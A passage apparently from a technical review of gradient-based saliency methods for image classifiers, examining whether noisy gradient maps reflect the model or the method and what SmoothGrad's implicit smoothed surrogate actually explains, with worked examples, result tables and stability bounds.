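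Kim and colleagues also hid parts of the network's internal feature maps for 100 images. Hiding activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead more than hiding activations on the background did. But they judged by eye that the network's filters responded about as often to the background as to the object. They also observed that in Inception v4 the background gradient was small near the output and grew as it passed back through the layers.

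Their remedy, RectGrad, lets the gradient through a unit only if the unit's activation multiplied by its gradient exceeds a threshold. In one of their examples, four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1,000, so the products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold lets only one unit's gradient through, RectGrad keeps the second unit and drops the fourth, which has the largest gradient but contributes nothing.

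Kim and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels from all the images and retraining the network. Removing the highest-scoring pixels should hurt accuracy most. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.5385 for RectGrad and 0.5568 for the raw gradient, which was no better than choosing pixels at random (0.5562). Multiplying the raw gradient by the input, which RectGrad also does as its last step, was enough to lower the area to 0.5408. Thresholding helped more in the reverse test, where removing the lowest-scoring pixels should leave accuracy high. The loss was 0.3382 for RectGrad, 0.4176 for gradient times input and 0.4455 for the raw gradient. RectGrad is therefore good at finding pixels that a network can do without, but a retrained network may manage without pixels that the original network used.

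### The case for a property of the model

Mehrpanah and colleagues reason in the opposite direction:

1. The raw gradient describes the network itself, with no substitute in between.
2. Networks with sharper transitions have grainier gradients.
3. Grain therefore reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information, and removing it makes the explanation less faithful.

They support the second premise with an experiment and with the theorem from the first section, that at very high frequencies the network's spectrum along pixel values and its gradient's spectrum across the image fall off in proportion. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah and colleagues had confirmed such a correlation only by looking at maps.

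The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory that treats a very wide trained network as a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Mehrpanah and colleagues replace this kernel with the Laplace kernel, e^(−|x − x′|), which closely resembles it but has a sharp peak where x and x′ are equal. They keep only one training image and compare it with the image being explained, moving across both from one side to the other. The kernel's derivative jumps where the brightness of one image crosses that of the other. Brightness changes gradually in photographs, so near the crossing the gap between the images grows in proportion to the distance moved. The derivative's jump with respect to pixel value therefore appears in the map as a jump between neighbouring pixels.

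For example, if the gap goes from −0.1 at one pixel to 0.1 at the next, the derivative of the Laplace kernel drops from 0.90 to −0.90. A Gaussian kernel, e^(−(x − x′)²), has a rounded peak, and its derivative drops only from 0.20 to −0.20.

Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The assumption of gradual change rules out sharp edges in the image. The proof also assumes that the network's learned features vary as gradually as the photographs do, which nobody has proved. They consider experiments essential because predictions from kernel theory can fail for real networks.

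Another gap in the proof is that it applies the kernel to one position at a time, whereas the paper defines such kernels by the distance between whole images. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the gradient of the Laplace kernel is the difference between the two images multiplied by a single number. This gradient is as smooth as the images and has no jump where their brightnesses cross. The argument works for a kernel based on the sum of absolute pixel differences, but not for every kernel the theorem is meant to cover.

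### Changing the sharpness

The experiment doesn't depend on the proof. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained simple convolutional networks with softplus units at different values of β, where a larger β means a sharper corner. Their four datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with 10 random seeds for each. To compare networks of similar quality, they stopped training at a validation accuracy of 80%, 70% or 60%, depending on the dataset.

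On all four, sharper activations gave grainier raw gradients on average. The average spatial frequency of the Imagenette maps, in the paper's units, was 0.202 with β = 0.9 and 0.390 with ReLU. The trend was less clear in networks trained for about 200 epochs without the accuracy limit.

Sharp activations are only one influence on the gradient's grain. Batch normalisation generally made the gradient much grainier, while depth made little difference. Contrary to the theory, a vision transformer trained on Imagenette had a grainier gradient with GELU, a smooth activation, than with ReLU (0.248 against 0.239). Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers correspond to a different kind of kernel. They also found that adding Gaussian noise to the training images barely affected the grain, although Smilkov and colleagues had reported cleaner maps from such training.

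These results are good evidence that the grain depends on the network, because the explanation method was the same throughout. They are weaker evidence that the network relies on high-frequency information for its predictions, because the experiment measured the gradients and did not test how altering fine detail in the images affects those predictions.

### The same grain can mean different things

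In both accounts, the grain comes from max-pooling, which is part of the network. Max-pooling creates sharp transitions because its output depends on one pixel until another pixel has a larger value. A network with average-pooling has a smoother gradient because it computes a different function. The remaining dispute is whether the grain matters, which depends on the size of the change being considered.

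Suppose a max-pooling unit receives two pixels with brightness 0.50 and 0.48. Its gradient is (1, 0), which is exactly right for a change of 0.01. But brightening the first pixel by 0.3 raises the output by 0.30, and brightening the second by 0.3 raises it by 0.28. Darkening the first by 0.3 lowers the output by only 0.02, because the second pixel is then the brighter one. The gradient really does differ between the two pixels, but that difference is almost no help in predicting the effect of larger changes, for which a smoothed map that scores the pixels equally is a better guide.

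In Herdt and colleagues' striding example, the fourth pixel in each block has a weight of −1 for every image, so brightening it by 0.3 lowers the output by 0.3, as the gradient predicts. Blurring the map gives every pixel a score of about 0.5, which has the wrong sign for a quarter of them. Muzellec and colleagues treat max-pooling and striding as sources of the same artefact, but in these examples smoothing corrects the max-pooling pattern and introduces errors into the striding pattern. In a full network, later ReLUs also affect how long either pattern lasts. To check whether a pattern holds, one can change single pixels by a visible amount and compare the change in output with the gradient's prediction.

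Herdt and colleagues provide some evidence from real networks. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions and a step that shrinks the image by interpolation, then trained these parts to imitate the layers they replaced. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and maps computed at its hidden layers became smoother. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate while their maps differ considerably in grain.

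The original pattern still seems to have carried information about the original network. With DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares activations with those for a baseline image, the new networks' insertion scores were 2.1% better on average but their deletion scores were 11.8% worse. Herdt and colleagues suspect that striding really makes the original networks give some pixels more weight than others.

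They also tried averaging the gradient over small shifts in the backward pass. Applying the same averaging in the forward pass lowered ResNet50's accuracy to 73.00%, but ResNet34's fell from 73.29% to 53.25%. Averaging that seems only to clean up the explanation map can therefore change the network drastically.

### Does the task need the complexity?

In the position paper *Toward a Principled Theory of XAI via Spectral Analysis*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2025) argue that the complexity of an explanation is intrinsic to the model rather than an artefact of the explanation method, but that not all of the model's complexity is necessary for the task. They therefore prefer to simplify the model before or during training and regard post-hoc smoothing as a last resort.

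Their evidence on the second question comes from Imagenette networks with β between 1 and 10, where smoother activations led to what they call a "minor decline" in validation accuracy. The earlier paper treats a similar experiment as showing the downside of restricting high-frequency information. Both descriptions can be right, since a small loss may be acceptable in one application and not in another.

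The position paper describes a smaller β as restricting the network to a smaller set of functions. But a softplus unit of one sharpness can reproduce any other exactly:

softplus_q(x) = (r/q) · softplus_r(qx/r)

A network can undo a small β by enlarging the weights into each unit and shrinking the weights out of it. Changing β therefore affects which functions training finds, but it doesn't change which functions the network can represent unless something limits the size of the weights.

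This partly supports Mehrpanah and colleagues' case, because the networks could have become as sharp as those with a larger β but learned the task fairly well without doing so. It also means that the lost accuracy may come from training difficulties, since standard starting weights suit ReLUs better. However, Imagenette has only ten easily distinguished classes, and a task that depends on fine texture might need more sharpness.

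### Adversarial training

Adversarial training simplifies gradients more forcefully. During training, an attacker changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network is trained to keep its error low despite these changes. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) examines why this training produces sparse maps, in which most pixels score close to zero.

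If the gradient is g, the worst such attack changes the score by about ε · Σ|gⱼ|. Resisting it therefore requires a small sum of absolute derivatives, and penalizing that sum favours gradients with many zeros. Suppose two classes differ by 3 units in one pixel and 1 unit in another, and a linear score has to separate them by 3. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are 0.9 and 0.3. The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are 1 and 0, so the second pixel disappears from the map.

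Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the amount of data and the number of units grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers achieve that loss, the networks approach one with the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and a measure of complexity.

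In this limit, a simpler gradient doesn't reduce accuracy, because training only selects among equally good classifiers. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for deep networks or for attacks of a fixed size. A sparse map also isn't necessarily smooth, since a few isolated bright pixels contain many high spatial frequencies.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combine adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, they blur each feature map with a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps with learned weights and add the result to the originals. The blur is part of the network during both training and prediction, so the raw gradient is the exact gradient of the smoothed network.

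The table compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blur. All the scores except accuracy are for raw gradients. Faithfulness here measures how much the network's performance drops when the highest-scoring pixels are replaced with estimates from their surroundings. Output instability compares changes in the map with changes in the class scores.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy, % | Sparseness (higher is sparser) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Output instability (lower is better) |
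|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 2.74 |
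| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 2.88 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with blur | 66.6 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 2.77 |

On Imagenette, the combined method raised the error rate from 3.7% to 33.4%, while sparseness barely changed. Adversarial training made output instability worse on all three datasets, and the blur only partly reversed this. The maps did stay more similar when noise was added to the image. The faithfulness scores are hard to compare because each map is tested on its own network, and a higher score could mean that the network is less robust to missing pixels.

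Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the blur. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. As the most comprehensible of the three maps, 58% chose the one with the blur, 27% the adversarial one and 15% the ordinary one.

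These ratings are good evidence that people prefer the cleaner maps. But the network the students said they trusted most is about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets than the one they trusted least. A clean map can evidently increase trust without an increase in accuracy to justify it.

The accuracy losses don't show whether the task needs complex gradients. Adversarial training requires a network to resist every small attack, which is much stricter than requiring a smooth map, and Bhusal and colleagues didn't train any network with the blur alone. Most of the loss came from the adversarial training, since adding the blur to it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on Imagenette and not at all on the two smaller datasets.

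### Explaining a different model

Simplifying the model changes which network is being explained. On Imagenette, the network with adversarial training and the blur must misclassify at least 29.7% of the test images that the ordinary network gets right. For those images, its clean maps explain mistakes that the ordinary network did not make. The problem would remain even if the two networks had similar accuracy, because Woerl and colleagues found that retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change its maps considerably.

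Someone who is still choosing a model can accept this, because the simpler network will also make the decisions. Retraining can't explain why a deployed network rejected a particular scan last month. That decision came from the old weights, so an explanation has to start from that network's gradients or outputs, even if they are noisy.

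## Which model a smoothed explanation describes, and why that goes unsaid

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's map converges to the gradient of a blurred model, f ∗ p, which gives each input the average score of its noisy copies. The map therefore explains this blurred model rather than the deployed network f. The change of model is easy to miss because smoothing leaves the network's weights as they are, whereas retraining a network to get cleaner maps openly replaces it.

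A surrogate is a simpler function that an explanation describes in place of the model. In their position paper, Mehrpanah and colleagues call f ∗ p an implicit surrogate, because SmoothGrad never constructs it. They add that its accuracy and its faithfulness to the network are typically unknown.

### A surrogate that nobody runs

Blurring a ReLU rounds off its corner, and no finite ReLU network has a rounded graph. The blurred model is therefore not strictly in the set of functions that ReLU networks can represent, though the position paper treats it as part of a smaller set within it. Nothing guarantees that the blurred model classifies images as well as the original.

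The blurred model may not choose the same class as the original network. Suppose the network's score for a class is close to 1 when a pixel's brightness is between 0.45 and 0.55, and close to 0 otherwise. If the pixel's brightness is 0.50 and SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, only 38% of the noisy copies stay inside that band, so the blurred model's score, which is the average over the copies, is about 0.38. If the class is accepted only when the score is above 0.5, SmoothGrad explains a model that would reject the class the original network accepts.

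Comparing the surrogate with the network takes almost no extra computation. To compute a gradient at a noisy copy of an image, software first has to run the network on that copy, which produces class scores that are normally discarded. Averaging each class's scores over the noisy copies estimates the surrogate's score for that class. Repeating this over a test set gives the surrogate's accuracy and the share of images on which it agrees with the network.

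Researchers do ask for such checks when the surrogate is explicit. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) criticises a method for explaining CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It argues that methods such as LIME fit their surrogates to the original model, whereas Grad-ECLIP puts the original weights into an altered model without retraining, and the altered model then performs very differently from the original. It adds that even two models with similar performance may reach their outputs in different ways. SmoothGrad also reuses the original weights and fits nothing to the network's outputs, so the same question arises of whether its smoothed model behaves like the original.

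A surrogate's agreement with the network and its accuracy on the task need separate checks. If a network is 90% accurate and a surrogate agrees with it on 92% of images, the surrogate's accuracy could be as low as 82%, because all the disagreements might be on images that the network gets right. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem in regression, where linear surrogates could match a network's outputs closely but miss what made the network better than simpler models. Several predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data. Agreement matters more to someone who wants to know why a network made a decision, while accuracy matters to a researcher who uses the explanation to learn about the data.

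### SmoothGrad as a fitted line

SmoothGrad also describes a second surrogate, which is easier to test. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad gives the same explanation, in expectation, as a variant of LIME that they call C-LIME (Continuous LIME). C-LIME runs the model on noisy copies of the input and fits a linear function to the outputs. Both explanations equal

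Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), where a is a noisy copy of the input

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which describes how much noise is added to each feature and how the noise in different features varies together. If the noise is independent and has the same σ for every feature, the theorem reduces to the covariance formula from the SmoothGrad section. The theorem also allows correlated noise, such as noise that brightens neighbouring pixels together.

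The equivalence holds only if the features are continuous and both methods draw their noisy copies of the input from the same Gaussian centred on it. C-LIME uses ordinary least squares and omits LIME's distance weights, limit on the number of features and default binning of feature values. The equivalence therefore doesn't cover the usual version of LIME for images, which greys out super-pixels.

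Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it requires a model whose output doesn't jump. Their proof uses Stein's lemma, which they state for functions whose derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. A step function from 0 to 1 meets both conditions, but C-LIME fits a nonzero slope to it, while the gradients SmoothGrad averages are all zero. The theorem therefore holds for ReLU networks but not for decision trees, whose output jumps.

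The experiments used small networks with ten units per hidden layer and at most 15 input features. One network predicted bankruptcies of Polish companies, and another predicted whether a visit to an online shop would end in a purchase. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave nearly identical explanations with as few as 100 noisy copies. Photographs have far more features and would need more copies. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and with the number of features times its logarithm for C-LIME.

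The equivalence is useful because one can measure how well a line fits. In the worked example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 3x₂, with σ = 0.1, the line with SmoothGrad's slopes of 1 and 3 accounts for 95% of the variance of the model's score over noisy copies, and the sine term accounts for the other 5%. The fit also distinguishes x² at x = 0 from a pixel that the model ignores, although SmoothGrad always gives both a score of zero. The value of x² varies over the noisy copies and the flat line explains none of that variation, whereas an ignored pixel causes no variation.

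### Local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this idea to eight explanation methods. In their framework, an explanation is the member g of a class of simple functions that best matches the model f over a chosen neighbourhood:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to it, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f at the changed input. All eight methods use linear functions for g, but they differ in how they change the input and in whether g must match the model's outputs or its gradients.

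| Method | Changed inputs | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Raw gradient | Gaussian noise added, with σ shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero | All features multiplied by the same random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | The same, with a factor very close to 1 | Gradients |
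| LIME, SHAP and occlusion | Some features set to zero | Outputs |

For SmoothGrad, the loss is the average of ‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖² over ξ, where w holds the slopes of the linear function. The mean minimizes average squared distance, so the best w is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

The loss at the best w is the variance of the gradients, which is VarGrad summed over all the pixels. VarGrad makes little sense as a measure of importance, but here it is the error of SmoothGrad's surrogate. In the worked example this error is 12.5, while the squared slopes of the line sum to 1² + 3² = 10. The line therefore accounts for only 44% of the average squared gradient, although it accounts for 95% of the variance of the score. Because a surrogate can predict outputs well and gradients badly, a claim that it agrees with the model has to specify which of them it matches.

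Hooker and colleagues observed that, for many images, the mean gradient is small compared with the mean squared gradient. The line that SmoothGrad describes therefore leaves out most of the network's gradient for those images.

Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework. Grad-CAM may still be useful, but one can't interpret its scores as the slopes of a function fitted this way.

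### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any of the simple functions can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d. This is because every simple function has an error of at least d at some input, and one can choose a neighbourhood around that input.

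In the worked example, the trade-off is that the raw gradient is more accurate for a small change in brightness and SmoothGrad is more accurate for a larger one. If pixel 1 gets brighter by 0.01, the score rises by 0.058. The raw gradient predicts a rise of 0.060, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 predicts 0.010. If the pixel gets brighter by 0.1, the score rises by only 0.004, while the raw gradient predicts 0.6 and SmoothGrad predicts 0.1.

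The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It rules out an explanation that is best for all purposes, and Han and colleagues conclude that looking for one without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. But the second neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about, such as images of pure static, so an explanation could still work well for every change a user is likely to make.

Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery for choosing between methods. If the model is linear, the explanation should return its weights. SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the raw gradient pass, while Integrated Gradients and LIME fail because they return each weight multiplied by its input. SmoothGrad passes at every noise scale σ, so the test can't help with choosing one. Han and colleagues leave that choice to the user, who has to decide which neighbourhood suits the purpose.

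The neighbourhood also affects evaluation. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions by a network that estimates life expectancy from country-level data, then altered the features with the lowest scores, which should barely change the output. Each method did well on the kind of change it was built from. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best.

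### What a gradient says about other inputs

An explanation can be exact and still give a user no information about how the model treats other inputs. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on other inputs. They start with all the functions the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed prediction. They then check whether keeping only the functions that also give the observed explanation reduces the number of ways a random sample of inputs could be labeled.

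A user who knows only that the model is differentiable cannot use the raw gradient at one input to rule out any labelling of the others, because the function can change in any way away from that input without affecting its gradient there. If the user also knows that gradients and curvature are low, the explanation becomes informative. For example, if a model of one variable has a slope of 3 at some input, and the slope changes by at most 2 per unit, increasing the input by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.29 and 0.31.

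Günther and colleagues say that many of their negative results also hold for explanations derived from the raw gradient. SmoothGrad falls outside that group because it uses gradients at other points, but a similar argument applies. A very narrow spike can change the model's output at another input while hardly affecting an average over noise, and a small adjustment elsewhere can cancel the rest of the effect. A SmoothGrad map therefore needs extra information too. A measured error of fit supplies some of it by showing how far the model's outputs on typical noisy copies are from the fitted line.

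Their theorems concern tabular data, and they leave image classification to future work. They also consider the problem less serious for debugging or data exploration than for legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to draw reliable conclusions from an explanation.

### The explanation gap

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a surrogate f̃ departs from the network f. They define the explanation gap as

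G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where the integral runs over the training data. The raw gradient has a gap of zero because it uses no surrogate.

They consider this hard to measure directly, since the surrogates are implicit and inaccessible, and use a proxy instead. The proxy starts from expected frequency (EF), the average spatial frequency of a map:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is the frequency across the image plane and S(ω) is the share of the map's power at that frequency. The calculation uses each pixel's rank instead of its score, so that a few very large values don't dominate. Grainy maps have a high expected frequency. The proxy for the gap, ΔEF, is the absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the raw gradient and the explanation.

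The table gives expected frequency multiplied by 10,000, with ΔEF in brackets, averaged over 1,000 images. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the first two networks on Imagenette, and the other two were already trained on ImageNet.

| Method | Small ReLU network | Same design with softplus | ResNet50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
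| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

SmoothGrad lowered expected frequency by about a quarter on the small ReLU network, by 6% on ResNet50 and by less than 1% on the transformer. Grad-CAM changed expected frequency the most on both ImageNet networks, halving it on ResNet50.

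The transformer's architecture may explain why SmoothGrad had so little effect there. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that a vision transformer's maps have a patchwork pattern, because the network cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The pattern remained after smoothing with 20 noisy copies. A pattern that comes from the architecture appears in the same place in every copy's map, so averaging doesn't remove it.

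### What the proxy misses

ΔEF compares how grainy two maps are, but not where their highlights fall. Shifting a whole map sideways doesn't change the strength of any frequency, so if a map is shifted from the dog in a photograph onto the cat next to it, the ΔEF between the original and shifted maps is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage. But for a model that adds up the first, third and fifth pixels in a strip of six, the correct map is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the map 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same expected frequency despite being wrong at every pixel. Reversing the sign of every score doesn't affect ΔEF either.

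Using too few noisy copies can also make SmoothGrad look more faithful by this measure. A map from a single copy is the raw gradient at a slightly different image. It is probably about as grainy as the original map, so its ΔEF is close to zero even if the two maps rank the pixels quite differently. The transformer's value of 0.001 therefore shows that SmoothGrad barely changed the graininess, but the scores of individual pixels may have changed considerably.

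The mathematical argument gives the proxy little support. Mehrpanah and colleagues model the network's spectrum with a Laplace kernel of adjustable width and show that, as the width becomes very large or very small, the gap and ΔEF grow or shrink at the same rate. Over a fixed range of frequencies, any other weighted sum of that spectrum would do the same, so the result gives no particular reason to choose expected frequency.

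They also wrongly assume that surrogates change only the high frequencies of the network's response to brightness. With 20% noise, SmoothGrad reduces even a wave that completes a single cycle between black and white to 45% of its height.

The proxy is unnecessary for SmoothGrad, whose map is the gradient of its surrogate. The gap for an image is therefore the sum of squared differences between this map and the raw gradient. At the origin in the worked example, the gap is (6 − 1)² + (3 − 3)² = 25. With 50 copies, sampling error adds about 0.25 on average. This direct comparison would also detect shifted highlights and reversed signs. It isn't available for Grad-CAM, whose map is not the gradient of any known surrogate.

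Even an exact gap can't show whether smoothing removes anything important, because every departure from the raw gradient by definition counts as a loss, including the removal of fluctuations that don't matter for the user's question.

### Assumptions and how to check them

Smoothing methods rely on several assumptions, most of which someone with access to the network could test.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | Possible check |
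|---|---|---|
| The fluctuations that smoothing removes are irrelevant | All | Alter the image in ways that the smoothed map treats as unimportant and measure the change in output |
| The neighbourhood is the right one | Averaging over inputs or weights | Predict the effects of the edits that the user cares about, and repeat with other noise scales |
| The model behaves normally when perturbed | Averaging over inputs or weights | Measure accuracy and confidence on the noisy images or with the altered weights |
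| Averaging each pixel separately is meaningful | Averaging over inputs, weights or trained networks | Look at how a pixel's score varies between maps, and whether highlights move |
| Neighbouring pixels can share credit | Map filtering | Alter single pixels and whole patches, and compare the effects |
| Smoothing each unit approximates smoothing the network | Softplus substitution and SmoothDiff | Compare the map with SmoothGrad's, using a very large number of copies |
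| The surrogate agrees with the model | All methods that have a surrogate | Compare their classes, scores and gradients |

Researchers have made some of these checks. Bykov and colleagues' rule uses measured accuracy to set the amount of weight noise, and Essafouri and colleagues tracked how far highlights moved. SmoothGrad's usual settings don't require a comparable check.

Two of the assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Removing slow fluctuations takes wide noise, but wide noise moves images further from the training data. For some networks, no σ may be both large enough to remove the unwanted fluctuations and small enough to keep the model's behaviour normal. Measuring accuracy and fit at several noise scales would reveal this problem, but inspecting the map would not, because the map keeps getting smoother as σ increases.

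Even if the check shows that the line fits well over independent pixel noise, the line may still fit poorly for a change that affects many pixels together, such as a shadow across the image. The check should therefore use changes like those the user has in mind.

### Why the assumptions stay implicit

One reason this goes unsaid is that nobody has a correct map to compare against. Smilkov and colleagues gave this as their reason for not running a quantitative test. If a surrogate rejects the class that the network chose, SmoothGrad still produces a map, which may look reasonable, so a failed assumption causes no visible error. Judging maps by eye makes the failure even harder to notice, because heavy smoothing tends to make a map look better whether or not the assumptions hold.

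Software packages also let users add smoothing to almost any gradient method, with a default noise scale and number of copies, so a user can produce a map without deciding which neighbourhood it should describe. Unlike LIME, SmoothGrad doesn't build a surrogate, so its users never have to write down the blurred model or find out how it performs.

Mehrpanah and colleagues give a historical reason in their position paper. They write that researchers began with input gradients, possibly because the weights of linear models are easy to interpret, and then found by experiment that averaging gave simpler maps. Researchers also had no agreed definition of an explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this freedom useful early in a field, but say it left later methods resting on heuristics and unstated assumptions.

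*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* is an example of this. It measures how much a training image influenced a prediction, then differentiates that measure to find which of the image's pixels were important. In the main text, the paper introduces SmoothGrad as a way to make the maps "more visually appealing". In an appendix, it acknowledges that the noise might reflect real features of the model, but then calls the sudden changes in the gradient "artifacts of the model's nonsmooth, piecewise-linear nature". If the changes come from the model's piecewise-linear form, however, they are properties of the model, and removing them needs a separate justification.

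In one test of its smoothed maps, the paper keeps only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, takes one more training step on the result and measures the change in the network's error on a test image. Keeping the top 10% of pixels reduced the error by 0.156, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%, so the maps evidently contain information about influence. But the comparison doesn't include unsmoothed maps, so it can't show whether smoothing helped. The paper also doesn't mention the surrogate. Averaging over noisy copies of a training image measures how sensitive the influence of noisy images would be to each pixel, although the network was trained on the clean image.

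Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend that researchers state where they think the complexity comes from and whether the task requires it. Doing so would clarify why someone chose to smooth, but researchers would still have to measure whether a particular surrogate agrees with the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues also propose replacing implicit surrogates with explicit low-pass filters, whose effects on simplicity and faithfulness researchers could calculate in advance.

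### When the coarse behaviour is the point

Smoothing has a good defence even if the fine detail it removes is meaningful. A user may want to know how the score responds to input changes large enough to see, and the raw gradient can be a worse guide to this than the smoothed one. On this view, SmoothGrad describes exactly how the score responds over a wider neighbourhood, so it is a mistake to call it an unfaithful version of the raw gradient.

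Han and colleagues' framework supports this defence. It treats the raw gradient as the limiting case in which the neighbourhood shrinks to a point, so the raw gradient also describes a straight line rather than the whole network. There is no special reason to base an explanation on infinitesimal changes, which can't occur in an ordinary digital image. With 256 levels of brightness, the smallest possible change to a pixel is about 0.004 of the full range.

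The defence requires the neighbourhood to match the user's question. If a doctor wants to know whether a scan would get the same diagnosis without a small shadow, a map averaged over noisy copies of the scan may not answer that, because adding random noise is different from removing a shadow. The defence also fails if the user picks the noise scale by looking at the maps, because the noise scale is part of the question and the user has then chosen it to suit the answer.

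A full explanation of the worked example would be: "With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, pixel 2 has three times the effect of pixel 1, and a line with these slopes accounts for 95% of the score's variance." A reader who cares about changes of 0.01 could then see that the explanation covers a neighbourhood ten times too wide.

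## Smoothing as protection against unstable explanations

Besides looking cleaner, a smoothed map changes less than a raw gradient when the input changes slightly. For input averaging, researchers can prove a limit on this change, and they have extended such proofs into guarantees about which pixels remain the highest ranked in a map.

### A limit on how fast the map can change

Suppose the network's gradient is never longer than L, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over a Gaussian cloud of noisy copies centred on the image x. If the image moves by δ, the cloud moves with it, and the map changes by

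∫ ∇f(u) [p(u − x − δ) − p(u − x)] du

where p is the noise distribution. Wherever the two clouds overlap, the gradient counts in both averages and cancels. What remains is at most L times the total difference between the two clouds, which is 2[2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1]. This is never more than √(2/π)·‖δ‖/σ, so

length of the change in the map ≤ L√(2/π)/σ × ‖δ‖ ≈ 0.80 × L‖δ‖/σ

Doubling the noise scale halves the limit. *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) proves a slightly looser version with a rate of L/σ. The constant 0.80 can't be lowered, because the derivative of f(x) = L|x| jumps from −L to L at zero, and its Gaussian average changes there at exactly the rate the limit allows.

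In the two-pixel network from the first section, the longest gradient is (0, −3), so L = 3. With σ = 0.05, moving from (0.8, 0.49) to (0.8, 0.51) can change the smoothed map by at most 0.96. The smoothed map actually changes by 0.48, while the raw gradient changes by 3.

The bound is much weaker for photographs. Two gradients of length at most L cannot differ by more than 2L, so the bound adds information only for steps shorter than about 2.5σ, or 0.38 when σ = 0.15. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by a single brightness level out of 256 moves the image by 1.5, about four times that limit.

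### Same prediction, different map

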